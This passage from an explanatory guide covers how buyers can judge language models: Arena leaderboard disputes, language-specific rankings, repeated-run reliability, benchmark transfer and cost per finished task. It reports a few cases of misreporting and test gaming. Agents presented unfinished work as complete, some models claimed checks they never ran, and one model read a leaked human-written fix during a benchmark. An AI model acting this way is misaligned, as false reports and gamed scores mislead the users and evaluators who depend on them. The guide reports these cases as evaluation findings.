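Llama 4 shows how private versions can mislead a buyer. Meta entered a different version on Arena from the one it released for download. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena added the downloadable version to the site and said it would tighten its rules.

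### Who gets the data

Developers can also use the prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. On some days, a single model from one of these companies appeared in up to 34% of votes, while no model from Reka, a smaller company, exceeded 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

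Arena also disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models and put it at 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about what counts as "open". The paper's current version gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models whose weights are public, for a total of 38.6%.

To measure how much the data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, taking 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples from Arena. They then tested the copies against another small model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of these comparisons. They scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

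Arena pointed out that a language model had judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment doesn't show a gain in human votes. The results are still a useful warning to buyers, because the training made the model much better at Arena-style prompts without improving its MMLU score.

### What Arena changed

Arena denied having a secret policy. It said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit several versions, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It also promised some changes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the current policy, meets some of the researchers' demands but not the main one:

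| What Singh and colleagues asked for | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Only the developer sees the scores of unreleased versions |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Several versions allowed, with no stated number |
| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show models more often when their ratings are uncertain | Usually an equal chance for each public model, with adjustments |
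| List every retired model | A public list |

Since September 2025, Arena has labeled the score of any model it tested before release "preliminary" until enough new votes come in, which addresses scores that were high by luck. A developer that wants an early listing must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the model if it isn't. This rule addresses the Llama 4 problem. But developers can still test many versions privately and release the one that voters like best.

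Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. A customer who used the same model without those instructions might have got different answers. This option does not appear in the current policy.

Both sides have a commercial interest. Cohere competes with the companies it says Arena favored, and Arena sells evaluations to model developers. By June 2026 its sales were running at $100 million a year.

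### Rankings by language

Even if every developer followed the same rules, a single ranking would still average over people who want different things. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed 89,193 Arena votes with a clear winner, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They built one global ranking and 388 others for groups of votes, such as Thai prompts or Portuguese creative writing.

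The top five models in the global ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average in the rankings for different language families. Grok 4 was third overall but last of the 52 models in the family that includes Arabic, Hausa and Somali. A company with Arabic-speaking customers could choose badly if it looked only at the global ranking.

The paper's best-known result is less convincing. In it, a ranking "covers" a vote if it gave the winner at least a certain chance of winning (the chart marks 65%). Five of the paper's rankings together covered over 96% of the votes, while the global ranking covered 21%. This seems to suggest that users fall into five groups with consistent tastes.

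However, a vote counts as covered if any one of the five rankings predicted it, so a ranking built from Thai votes can cover an English vote. Five random rankings with wide gaps between the models would each predict about half the votes correctly, and at least one of them would be right about 97% of the time (1 − (1/2)^5). The global ranking makes only one prediction per vote, and it covers a vote only if the winner was at least 108 points ahead on Arena's scale. Few pairs of strong models are that far apart.

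The smaller rankings are also unreliable. Some are based on as few as 50 votes, fewer than the number of models in the study, and the researchers tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to build it.

The paper also says that the top 50 models on Arena's site were within 50 points of each other, and calls them statistically indistinguishable. It converts a 50-point gap to a 53% chance that the higher-rated model wins, using a formula in its appendix that has e (about 2.718) in place of 10. On Arena's scale the chance is 57%, which is easy to tell from 50% with thousands of votes.

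The paper also gives two figures, "nearly two-thirds" and 72%, for the share of votes that cancel out. Neither is surprising for closely matched models. If 64 voters in 100 choose A and 36 choose B, the 36 votes for B cancel 36 votes for A, so 72 votes cancel out.

The evidence that language matters is better. Gaps between models were much wider in rankings for a single language than in rankings for random groups of votes or a single type of task. Some of the difference could be noise from small groups of votes, but models also learn from far less text in some languages than in others. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that French made up only 0.16% of the training text for Llama 2, an older Meta model.

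The French government runs a voting site similar to Arena. It has collected over 250,000 votes, and about 89% of its prompts are in French. A company with French customers may learn more from this ranking than from Arena's global one. But schools and universities use the site widely, and science and education account for 32% of the topics. A French bank should therefore treat the positions as "indicative rather than definitive", as the site's developers describe them.

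Arena's visitors don't represent the general public either. Singh and colleagues note that software developers are overrepresented, and that a sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about Star Trek but none about Chaucer. The prompts also change over time. The share in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, which would help a model that is good at Russian even if the model hadn't changed.

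A retired model gets no votes on newer prompts, so its rating may be out of date. Retiring a model can also distort other models' ratings. Singh and colleagues simulated four models while the prompts shifted from one type of task to another. When they removed one model halfway through, the final ranking of all four changed.

Arena's separate rankings for some languages and for eight occupational fields, including medicine and law, can represent a buyer's users more closely than the overall ranking. They are based on fewer votes, so each model's range of possible ranks matters more.

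### What voters can judge

People can tell which of two answers is clearer, has a better tone or seems more helpful. For a birthday poem or a polite letter of complaint, that may be all that matters. Facts are harder to judge, because someone who asks how much notice a landlord has to give probably doesn't know the answer, and checking it takes much longer than voting.

Arena studied this problem in July 2026 by using AI agents to check over 2 million claims against the web. In ordinary text chats, 87% of the claims were true. Answers averaged five claims each, so there were about two false claims for every three answers.

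Voters' preferences correlated positively but only weakly with factual accuracy. Most of the models that voters liked best scored lower when accuracy counted towards the rating. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 dropped sharply, while OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models generally rose or stayed level. Claims about law and government were the least accurate.

Arena now offers a version of the ranking that gives accuracy a default weight of 25%. Visitors have to turn it on, as Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains. Anyone choosing a model to answer factual questions should use this version, but its scores are only a rough guide. They depend on the AI checkers, and they average over all the claims in an answer, so a wrong dose of medicine counts no more than a wrong date.

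Long tasks are also hard to judge by comparing two answers. If a model spends an hour building a spreadsheet, the user may not find the broken formula until the following week. For its ranking of agents, which launched in June 2026, Arena doesn't use paired votes. It assigns a model to each session at random and originally tracked five signals:

- whether the user marks the task as a success
- whether the user praises the work more than they complain
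- whether the model fixes mistakes that the user points out
- how quickly it recovers from errors on the command line
- whether it tries to use tools that don't exist

Random assignment stops one model from getting all the easy tasks. But the first three signals still depend on the user noticing mistakes, and Arena found that agents sometimes presented unfinished work as complete. In October 2026, Arena also reported that even leading models had claimed to run checks that they hadn't run.

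The signals can be misleading. The third signal rewarded a model for fixing a mistake but gave no credit to a model that hadn't made one, until Arena changed it in September 2026.

### When votes are good evidence

A vote-based ranking is most useful to a company building a general chat product for people like Arena's visitors. Its customers will also judge answers by reading them, and may leave if they don't like them. The company should still use the ranking for its customers' main language, check that the score isn't preliminary, and look at how the model does when accuracy counts. A 100-point lead that remains after those checks is a good reason to shortlist a model.

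The same lead means much less to a company that wants to extract figures from invoices, because the figures are either right or wrong and a pleasant tone doesn't make them more accurate.

A company can also hold its own vote by showing its users two unlabelled answers to their own questions, in random order. If users prefer one model 57% of the time, the company needs about 400 votes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 50 votes, it would usually miss the difference. The votes should come from many different people, because 100 votes from one person mostly reflect that person's taste. Someone who knows the subject should then check the facts in a sample of the winning answers.

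## Whether results hold on new tasks and repeated runs

A company that runs its own vote or test learns how the candidate models did on one set of tasks at one time. After the purchase, it will use the model for tasks it never tried, and it may repeat some of them thousands of times. Predictive validity is how well results on a test predict results on tasks outside it.

Researchers often measure this by ranking the same systems on two sets of tasks and calculating the rank correlation. If there are no ties, the usual formula (Spearman's) is:

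rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of systems and *d* is the difference between a system's two positions. Suppose five models come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th on a public test, but 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th on a company's own work. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Even with this high correlation, a company that chose the public winner would get only the second-best model for its own work.

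### A competition with hidden tasks

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, argue that leaderboards should rank AI agents by how well their results carry over to new tasks. Much of their evidence comes from a 2025 competition to build agents for maintaining industrial equipment such as chillers. The competition attracted 149 teams, but only about 24 ever scored above zero.

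*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which every team used the same model, Llama 3 70B. In the planning track, teams improved the prompts that turn a request into a plan. In the execution track, they improved the software that carries out the plan. The teams' agents first attempted 11 public scenarios, and the organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden ones with unfamiliar types of equipment.

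| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams compared | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Rank correlation, public and hidden | 0.69 | -0.13 |
| Largest change in a team's rank | 8 places | 9 places |

The public planning ranking predicted the hidden one fairly well, although scores fell by 11.3 points on average. Some of that drop may be the winner's curse, because the organisers picked each team's best public entry. But they did the same for execution, where scores fell by only 1.4 points, so the hidden planning scenarios may have been harder.

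In the execution track, the public leader fell from 8 of 11 scenarios to 5, while two other teams rose from 5 to 7. But 13 teams are too few for a firm conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about -0.64 to 0.45, which includes both a strong reversal and moderate agreement.

There were also few scenarios. A score of 54% on 11 scenarios has a standard error of about 15 points, so the two rankings could differ greatly even if every agent was equally good at the hidden and public scenarios. Since all the teams used the same model, the competition compared agent designs and can't show whether a ranking of models would hold on hidden scenarios.

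The runner-up would have won if the organisers had scaled the scores correctly. One component was supposed to count for 10% of each track's score, but they measured it from 0 to 1 and the others from 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* also cites an analysis of six agent benchmarks in which rank correlations between benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. A buyer doesn't know in advance where in that range the correlation between a benchmark and the buyer's own tasks would fall.

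This position paper proposes a ranking score that nobody has tested. The score is a system's average result minus two penalties, one if the system's rank changes between sets of tasks and one if its results vary widely between scenarios. The researchers haven't settled how large the penalties should be.

Their three suggested checks are useful even without the score. The first is to hold back some tasks of the same kind. The second is to rank agents on one kind of equipment, such as chillers, and test them on another, such as hydraulic pumps. The third is to reword the requests, rename the equipment or add irrelevant details. For the second check, an insurer could rank models on car claims and see whether the order holds for home claims.

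### The same model in different software

A ranking can also change when the tasks stay the same but the test harness changes. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied this with 30,859 attempts on 22 agent benchmarks. They calculated how much of the variation in results comes from lasting differences between models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

reliability = M / (M + T/t + H/h + E/(t × h))

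*M* is the variation from lasting differences between models. *T* is the variation from some models suiting particular tasks, *H* is the same for harnesses, and *E* is all other variation. The benchmark has *t* tasks and *h* harnesses.

Adding tasks shrinks the second and fourth terms in the denominator but does not change H/h. Nine of the benchmarks had only two or three harnesses each, and even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised their reliability by at most about 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would help more, raising the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

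Rankings of complete systems, each a model in a fixed harness, had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99, compared with 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models. A company buying a finished coding agent therefore has more reason to trust a ranking of finished agents than does a company that plans to build its own software around the winning model. The high figures apply only to new tasks of the kind in the benchmark.

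### What an average success rate hides

If a model had an independent 90% chance of success on every attempt, it would succeed eight times in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸ = 0.43).

Results from repeated attempts at the same task are correlated, because some tasks are much harder for a model than others. For example, Model A might always solve nine tasks out of ten and always fail the tenth, while Model B has a 90% chance of solving each task. Both can score 90% on a benchmark that runs each task once, so the score doesn't show the difference between them. If a company picks a task at random and runs it eight times, A has a 90% chance of solving it every time and B has a 43% chance.

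Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts. If *p* is the model's chance of solving a particular task, then:

- pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, is 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k, the chance of success in all *k* attempts, is p^k

Each repeated-run measure is calculated for each task and then averaged across tasks, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) does for pass@k. Raising the overall average success rate to the power of *k* would assume that a model is equally likely to succeed on every task.

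Which model is better depends on the job. A company that repeats the same few workflows can test model A on them, find the ones it fails and give those to staff. Model B could fail on any task, but if the failure is detected, a second attempt usually succeeds. On eight different tasks picked at random, with one attempt each, both models have a 43% chance of completing all eight.

### Repeated runs of business tasks

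Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. After every attempt, their software checked the simulated company's records and failed the model for any wrong, missing or extra change.

Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and solved 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. On the other 52.5% of tasks, its success rate was about 36%. If each attempt had had an independent 66.5% chance of success, whatever the task, it would have solved only about 0.03% of the tasks all 20 times. Its performance was therefore much closer to model A's than to model B's.

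Kimi-K3 succeeded on 57.4% of attempts but solved only 17.6% of the tasks on every attempt. It trailed Opus 5 by 9 points on the first measure and by 30 points on the second. A buyer who saw only the 9-point gap might accept it for a lower price, without realising how many fewer workflows Kimi-K3 could handle reliably.

A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts but only 10.9% in all 20. Retrying works well for code that a company can test before using. It is riskier for refunds, because a failed attempt may already have changed a customer's record. Many failed attempts also made valid changes to the records and ended normally, so the company wouldn't have seen an error message.

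Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied how consistency has changed over time. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Where they could, they set the "temperature", which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. Results still varied between runs. Possible reasons include rounding in the calculations and the number of requests a server is handling.

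Each task's consistency score was (2p − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models. A broader measure of reliability, which also covered rewording, tool failures and the models' confidence in their own answers, improved only slightly in 24 months, while accuracy rose much more.

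The consistency score also gives full marks to a model that fails every time. This may partly explain why small models often did as well as large ones or better. Pass^k is a better measure for buyers because it counts a task as passed only if the model succeeds in all k runs.

Rewording a request (for example, from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan") lowered some models' scores much more than others', although most models handled simulated tool failures well. The researchers tested only models released by mid-2026 and used one harness per benchmark, so scores might be higher with later models or other harnesses.

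### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Newer models are still inconsistent on much simpler tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that most people can answer. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

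The researchers, who work at Google, ran every question six times on each of 18 models. They then estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of a family's four questions four times. By this strict standard, a model that answers three of the questions correctly in all six runs and the fourth in five of six scores one third for that family, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four runs from six avoid the mistake.

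The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. The table shows four of the 18 models. The last column is the single-try score raised to the power of 16.

| Model | One try | All 16 answers | All 16, if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
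| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The 6.6-point gap between the first and last models grows to 29.4 points. On average, about half of a model's shortfall came from questions it got wrong all six times, and half from questions it got right only some of the time. When one of the 12 best models failed on a family of four questions, it usually got only one of them wrong. A company that tries only one wording of a request could easily miss the one that fails.

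About 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, and more reasoning hardly helped with these. Going from low to high effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's 16-answer score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision questions. This matters much more to a company that wants a model to read photographs of electricity meters than to one that works only with text.

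The researchers kept only questions that had made at least one model fail, so the scores are a poor estimate of how often a model will fail at ordinary work. Most of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished writing the questions, so the selection did not target those models directly. A Google model graded the answers, but OpenAI's models took the top two places.

The comparison with people is also incomplete, because the human testers did not try the variants or answer 16 times. Individual testers, working without tools, got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is below the best models' scores on one try.

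A buyer can run a similar test by giving each shortlisted model the buyer's own tasks in several wordings and repeating each one. Five runs are a start, but a model that fails a task one time in ten will still pass all five 59% of the time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends comparing two models by their number of successes on each task. This can reveal an improvement from one success in three runs to two, even if no task succeeds every time yet.

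### The case for a general ability

There is good evidence that benchmark scores do carry over to other tasks. Epoch AI compared how its benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If a model that does well at mathematics also tends to do well at coding and common-sense reasoning, it will probably do well at a company's work too, even if no benchmark covers it. (Desai and colleagues found a similar overlap between reasoning and knowledge tests.)

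In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Where models had taken the same tests, two underlying numbers per model explained more than 90% of the variation in scores. The researchers then hid some scores and predicted them from the rest.

In their most realistic test, they predicted the scores of 27 models, using only five of each model's own scores and data from models released before it. The typical (median) error was 4.8 points. That is a strong result for a buyer who wants a rough idea of a new model's abilities within days of its release. But the predictions were for other public benchmarks, which developers know about and may train for. The study doesn't show that the predictions would be as accurate for a company's private work.

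Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible reasons why benchmark scores rise together. A single deep ability may improve everything at once, in which case a model's general score should predict its performance on unusual work. Or developers may be paying for separate improvements in every area that customers care about. The scores would look much the same in both cases, but in the second, models might not improve on a task that no developer had worked on.

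In Epoch's data, one general factor accounted for about half the variation. A second, much weaker factor was higher in models that were good at working as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. Epoch takes this as slight evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents.

### Rankings after equal preparation

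Benchmarks may also rank models differently because some models have had more training for certain kinds of test. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) removed this advantage by giving 61 models the same extra training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order on both benchmarks minus the share in the opposite order.

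The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. If there are no ties, two benchmarks on average put about 76% of model pairs in the same order before the training and 88% after it. Much of the apparent disagreement between benchmarks therefore came from unequal practice among the models.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, got a similar result with a different method. Their models trained on the benchmark's own questions, treating their most common answer to each as correct, and needed only one question with a supplied answer. Rankings on two mathematics tests became much more consistent. In one comparison, a 27-point average gap between a basic model and versions trained for mathematics almost disappeared. They also found that the first method is sensitive to the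 choice of training data, which could change one model's score on a mathematics test by more than 16 points.

These results are most useful to a company that plans to train a model on its own examples, because they suggest that the best starting point for one task is often the best for others. A company that will use the model as released should look at ordinary scores, which reflect any lack of practice. Zhang and colleagues' models had between 70 million and 14 billion parameters, and that range probably explains part of the agreement, as in Desai and colleagues' study.

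### Telling two leaders apart

Epoch gives the same warning about its own correlations, since some of its benchmarks cover models released years apart. If scores follow a bell curve, a standard formula gives the correlation in a narrower group, such as a buyer's shortlist:

r_narrow = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here *r* is the correlation among all the models, and *u* is the spread of the shortlisted models' test scores divided by the spread of all the models' scores. If *r* is Epoch's 0.73 and *u* is 0.25, the correlation among the shortlisted models falls to about 0.26. The test is no worse, but the shortlisted models differ less in general ability, so their particular strengths matter more.

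Zeng and Papailiopoulos's results show the same thing. Their predictions put 92.1% of model pairs in the right order when the true scores were at least five points apart, and 83.8% when they included every pair that wasn't tied. From the number of pairs in each group, the predictions must have been right only about 56% of the time for models less than five points apart, hardly better than tossing a coin. (This is a rough estimate, because the published percentages are medians across benchmarks.)

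Benchmarks that test the same skill can rank models differently, even when a single general factor explains most of the variation in scores. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, found that one such factor explained 95% of the variation. But for two benchmarks that test how well models rate the severity of software vulnerabilities, the rankings of the same ten models had a Kendall's tau of only 0.29. For identifying who was behind an attack, it was 0.24. The benchmarks had different rules for extracting and scoring answers, which may explain some of the disagreement.

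Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on Epoch's index in November 2026, but on Humanity's First Exam they were almost 19 points apart when all 16 answers had to be right. Refusals and technical failures explain only about three points of that gap. A company choosing between them to read photographs or scanned forms would learn more from testing both models several times on each of a few dozen of its own images than from their positions on the index.

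## Cost and response time

A company that runs two models on a few dozen of its own images can also measure what each one costs and how long it takes. Those figures can reverse a choice based on accuracy. A less accurate model may be cheaper even after the company has paid people to fix its mistakes, and a more accurate one may respond so slowly that customers on the phone hang up before it answers.

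### What a finished task costs

Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Input tokens, which the model reads, usually cost less than output tokens, which it writes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers bill for this as output even when the customer can't see it. An agent works in many steps and sends its whole history back to the model at each one. Providers can store the repeated part, called cached input, and charge less for it.

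Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, calculate the cost of one call as:

cost = (I − R − W) × p_I + R × p_R + W × p_W + O × p_O

*I* is the total number of input tokens, *R* the number read from the cache, *W* the number written to it, and *O* the number of output tokens, including reasoning tokens. Each *p* is the matching price per token.

The largest part of a model's bill depends on the task. Across the reasoning models in *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), hidden reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost. Coding agents' costs are split differently because they process so much input. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), cached input was 90% of an agent's tokens at low effort but only 27% of its bill, while output was under 4% of the tokens and 54% of the bill.

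Some attempts fail, so a buyer also has to count the cost of finding and repairing the failures. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, checking an output costs *v*, and repairing a failure costs *F*, then:

cost per finished task = c + v + (1 − p) × F

Suppose model A succeeds 90% of the time at $0.40 a try, and model B succeeds 84% of the time at $0.05. Checking costs the same for both, so the comparison can omit it. If each failure costs F, a try costs $0.40 + 0.10F on average with A and $0.05 + 0.16F with B. The two are equal when F is 0.35/0.06, or about $5.83.

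| Cost of repairing a failure | Model A, per finished task | Model B, per finished task |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.50 | $0.21 |
| $5.83 | $0.98 | $0.98 |
| $20 | $2.40 | $3.25 |

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) values people's time at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. At that rate, $5.83 pays for about ten minutes of work. Model B is the better choice for sorting emails that a clerk can refile in seconds, and model A is better for reports that take half an hour to correct. Checking each output for two minutes adds $1.12 per task, which is more than either model costs.

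The break-even point depends heavily on the six-point gap in accuracy, which could easily be due to chance on a test of 100 tasks. If the true gap is three points, the break-even point doubles to $11.67.

A company that can detect failures automatically can also try B first and send only its failures to A. The average cost per task is then $0.05 + 0.16 × $0.40, or about $0.11. If A solves half of the tasks that B fails, the company completes 92% of its tasks, more than with either model alone, for about a quarter of A's price.

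### Why price lists mislead

In September 2026, a million output tokens cost $0.50 with Grok-4.1-Fast, $30 with GPT-5.5 and $60 with o1, according to *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026). OpenAI released o1 in 2024, so an old model can cost twice as much per token as a newer, stronger one from the same company. A price per token also doesn't show how many tokens a model will use.

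In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on nine sets of tasks and compared the bills for every pair of models on each set. In 55 of the 252 comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower list price cost more to run.

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash solved a mathematics problem about a lottery in much the same way. GPT-5.2 used 461 tokens for reasoning and 562 for its answer, while Gemini used 11,749 for reasoning and 586 for its answer. Output tokens were priced at $14 per million for GPT-5.2 and $3 per million for Gemini, but the output cost 1.4 cents from GPT-5.2 and 3.7 cents from Gemini. When the researchers left reasoning tokens out of the bills, the number of such reversals fell by 70%.

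A May 2026 revision of *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* covers 12 sets of tasks, including agent tasks, and puts the share of reversals at 32%. Some models took ten times as many steps as others on the same task. List prices still gave the right order about two-thirds of the time, so they are somewhat useful for drawing up a shortlist.

Anthropic sells Sonnet as a cheaper line than Opus, but Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5 would cost more per task than Opus 4.8 once a promotional price ended. At maximum effort, Sonnet 5 used about 40% more output tokens per task than the previous Sonnet. Models also divide text into tokens differently. In *Switchcraft* (2026), the same prompts came to about twice as many input tokens for Qwen-3.5-9B as for OpenAI's GPT models.

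Costs are hard to predict even for a single model. Chen and colleagues found that the number of reasoning tokens could vary 9.7-fold when they sent the same question again. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, measured the spread on 30 problems from the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, without specifying an effort level:

| Model | Correct answers | Average cost per call | Cost per correct answer | Median call | 95th percentile | Most expensive call |
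|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28 of 30 | $0.023 | $0.025 | $0.018 | $0.051 | $0.089 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 137 of 150 | $0.070 | $0.077 | $0.041 | $0.244 | $0.533 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 30 of 30 | $0.216 | $0.216 | $0.105 | $0.727 | $1.989 |

One problem accounted for 31% of Fable 5's total cost. A company that budgeted from the median cost per call would have set aside about half of what it needed.

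Fable 5 solved two more problems than Terra and cost $5.78 more, or $2.89 per extra correct answer. On these figures, Fable 5 is worth the extra money if a wrong answer costs more than $2.89 to fix, though a difference of two problems in 30 could be due to chance.

The models also did not all run at the same reasoning effort. Moon found that the GPT-5.6 models use medium effort when the setting is omitted, while the documented default for Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 is high. A buyer who compares models at their default settings may therefore be comparing different amounts of reasoning.

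### Paying for more reasoning

Sun and colleagues ran eight models on four benchmarks at several effort levels. On tasks that a model solved at every level, extra effort could only add cost, and it added as much as 42 times the cost of the lowest level. For GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Bench Pro, the average cost of these tasks rose from $0.27 to $1.24. The model reasoned more in each call and made 28 calls per task instead of 15, reading its growing history each time.

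Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money. In one comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off as at low effort, because it averaged 21.5 calls per task instead of 5.4.

Higher effort often solved more tasks, but there were exceptions. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at the next level up, where it solved five tasks it had failed at high effort and failed eight it had solved. With only one run at each level, this difference could easily be due to chance. The result doesn't show that the extra effort did harm, but it gives a buyer no reason to pay for it.

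Leaked answers can also make high effort look more useful than it is. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol read the human-written fix in the project's history on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at very high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at very high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

One recommendation is to start at the lowest effort and move to the highest only when a check shows that the first attempt failed. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17%, compared with always using the highest effort. Part of the gain comes from giving the model a second attempt at hard tasks, which the fixed setting does not allow. Four of the eight models cost more this way on Terminal-Bench. The method suits code that comes with good tests, but not work that lacks such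 a check, such as a letter to an angry customer.

### The accuracy-cost frontier

The accuracy-cost frontier is the set of options that no other option beats on both accuracy and cost. Suppose a buyer choosing between A and B also considers model C, which succeeds 82% of the time at $0.20. Model B is cheaper and more accurate, so C is off the frontier and the buyer can drop it unless it has some other advantage.

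Another model, D, succeeds 85% of the time at $0.35 a task. It is on the frontier because B is less accurate and A is more expensive. It is still a poor buy, because a company could get the same success rate for about $0.11 a task by sending a randomly chosen sixth of its tasks to A and the rest to B. For this reason, some frontier charts join the best options with straight lines and leave out anything below them.

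Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), published such charts for nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They ran the models in several harnesses and recorded the cost of every run. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000 in total. They also publish the agents' logs, so others can check the costs.

On average, less than a third of the models were on a benchmark's cost-accuracy frontier, and the most expensive run was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier for seven. It may still not have been accurate enough for those tasks, since a very cheap model can reach the frontier with low accuracy.

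Spending more does not always make results much more accurate. Running the whole Online Mind2Web benchmark, which tests the use of websites, cost $171 with GPT-5 in one harness and $1,577 with Claude Sonnet 4 in another, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

Kapoor and colleagues also compared lower and higher reasoning effort 36 times, and in 21 cases accuracy stayed the same or fell with higher effort. They summarize this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which overstates the result because the 21 cases include ties. The result may not hold for current models, since the models tested date from 2025 and the high setting for the Claude models allowed only 4,096 reasoning tokens.

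A cost-accuracy frontier can go out of date when prices change, even if the models stay the same. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release. The frontier also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. On a benchmark of web tasks, an agent that gives up and one that leaks the user's credit card number both score zero, although the two failures cost very different amounts to repair.

### Whether the dearer agent is really better

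Srinivasan and Menzies asked how much of HAL's frontiers would survive a statistical test. They extracted 58,197 records from HAL's logs, each covering one agent's attempt at one task. After dropping benchmarks and runs with incomplete data, they analysed 20,633 records from 262 runs on seven benchmarks.

The researchers compared each agent on the frontier with the next more expensive one, task by task. In 27 of the 35 comparisons, they couldn't tell statistically whether the more expensive agent was more accurate.

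| Benchmark | Tasks | Unresolved frontier steps | Smallest gap the test could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repairs) | 48 | 3 of 4 | 12.5 points |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 307 | 0 of 4 | 2.0 points |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 2 of 2 | 9.2 points |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing research) | 45 | 7 of 8 | 13.3 points |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 7 of 9 | 3.6 points |
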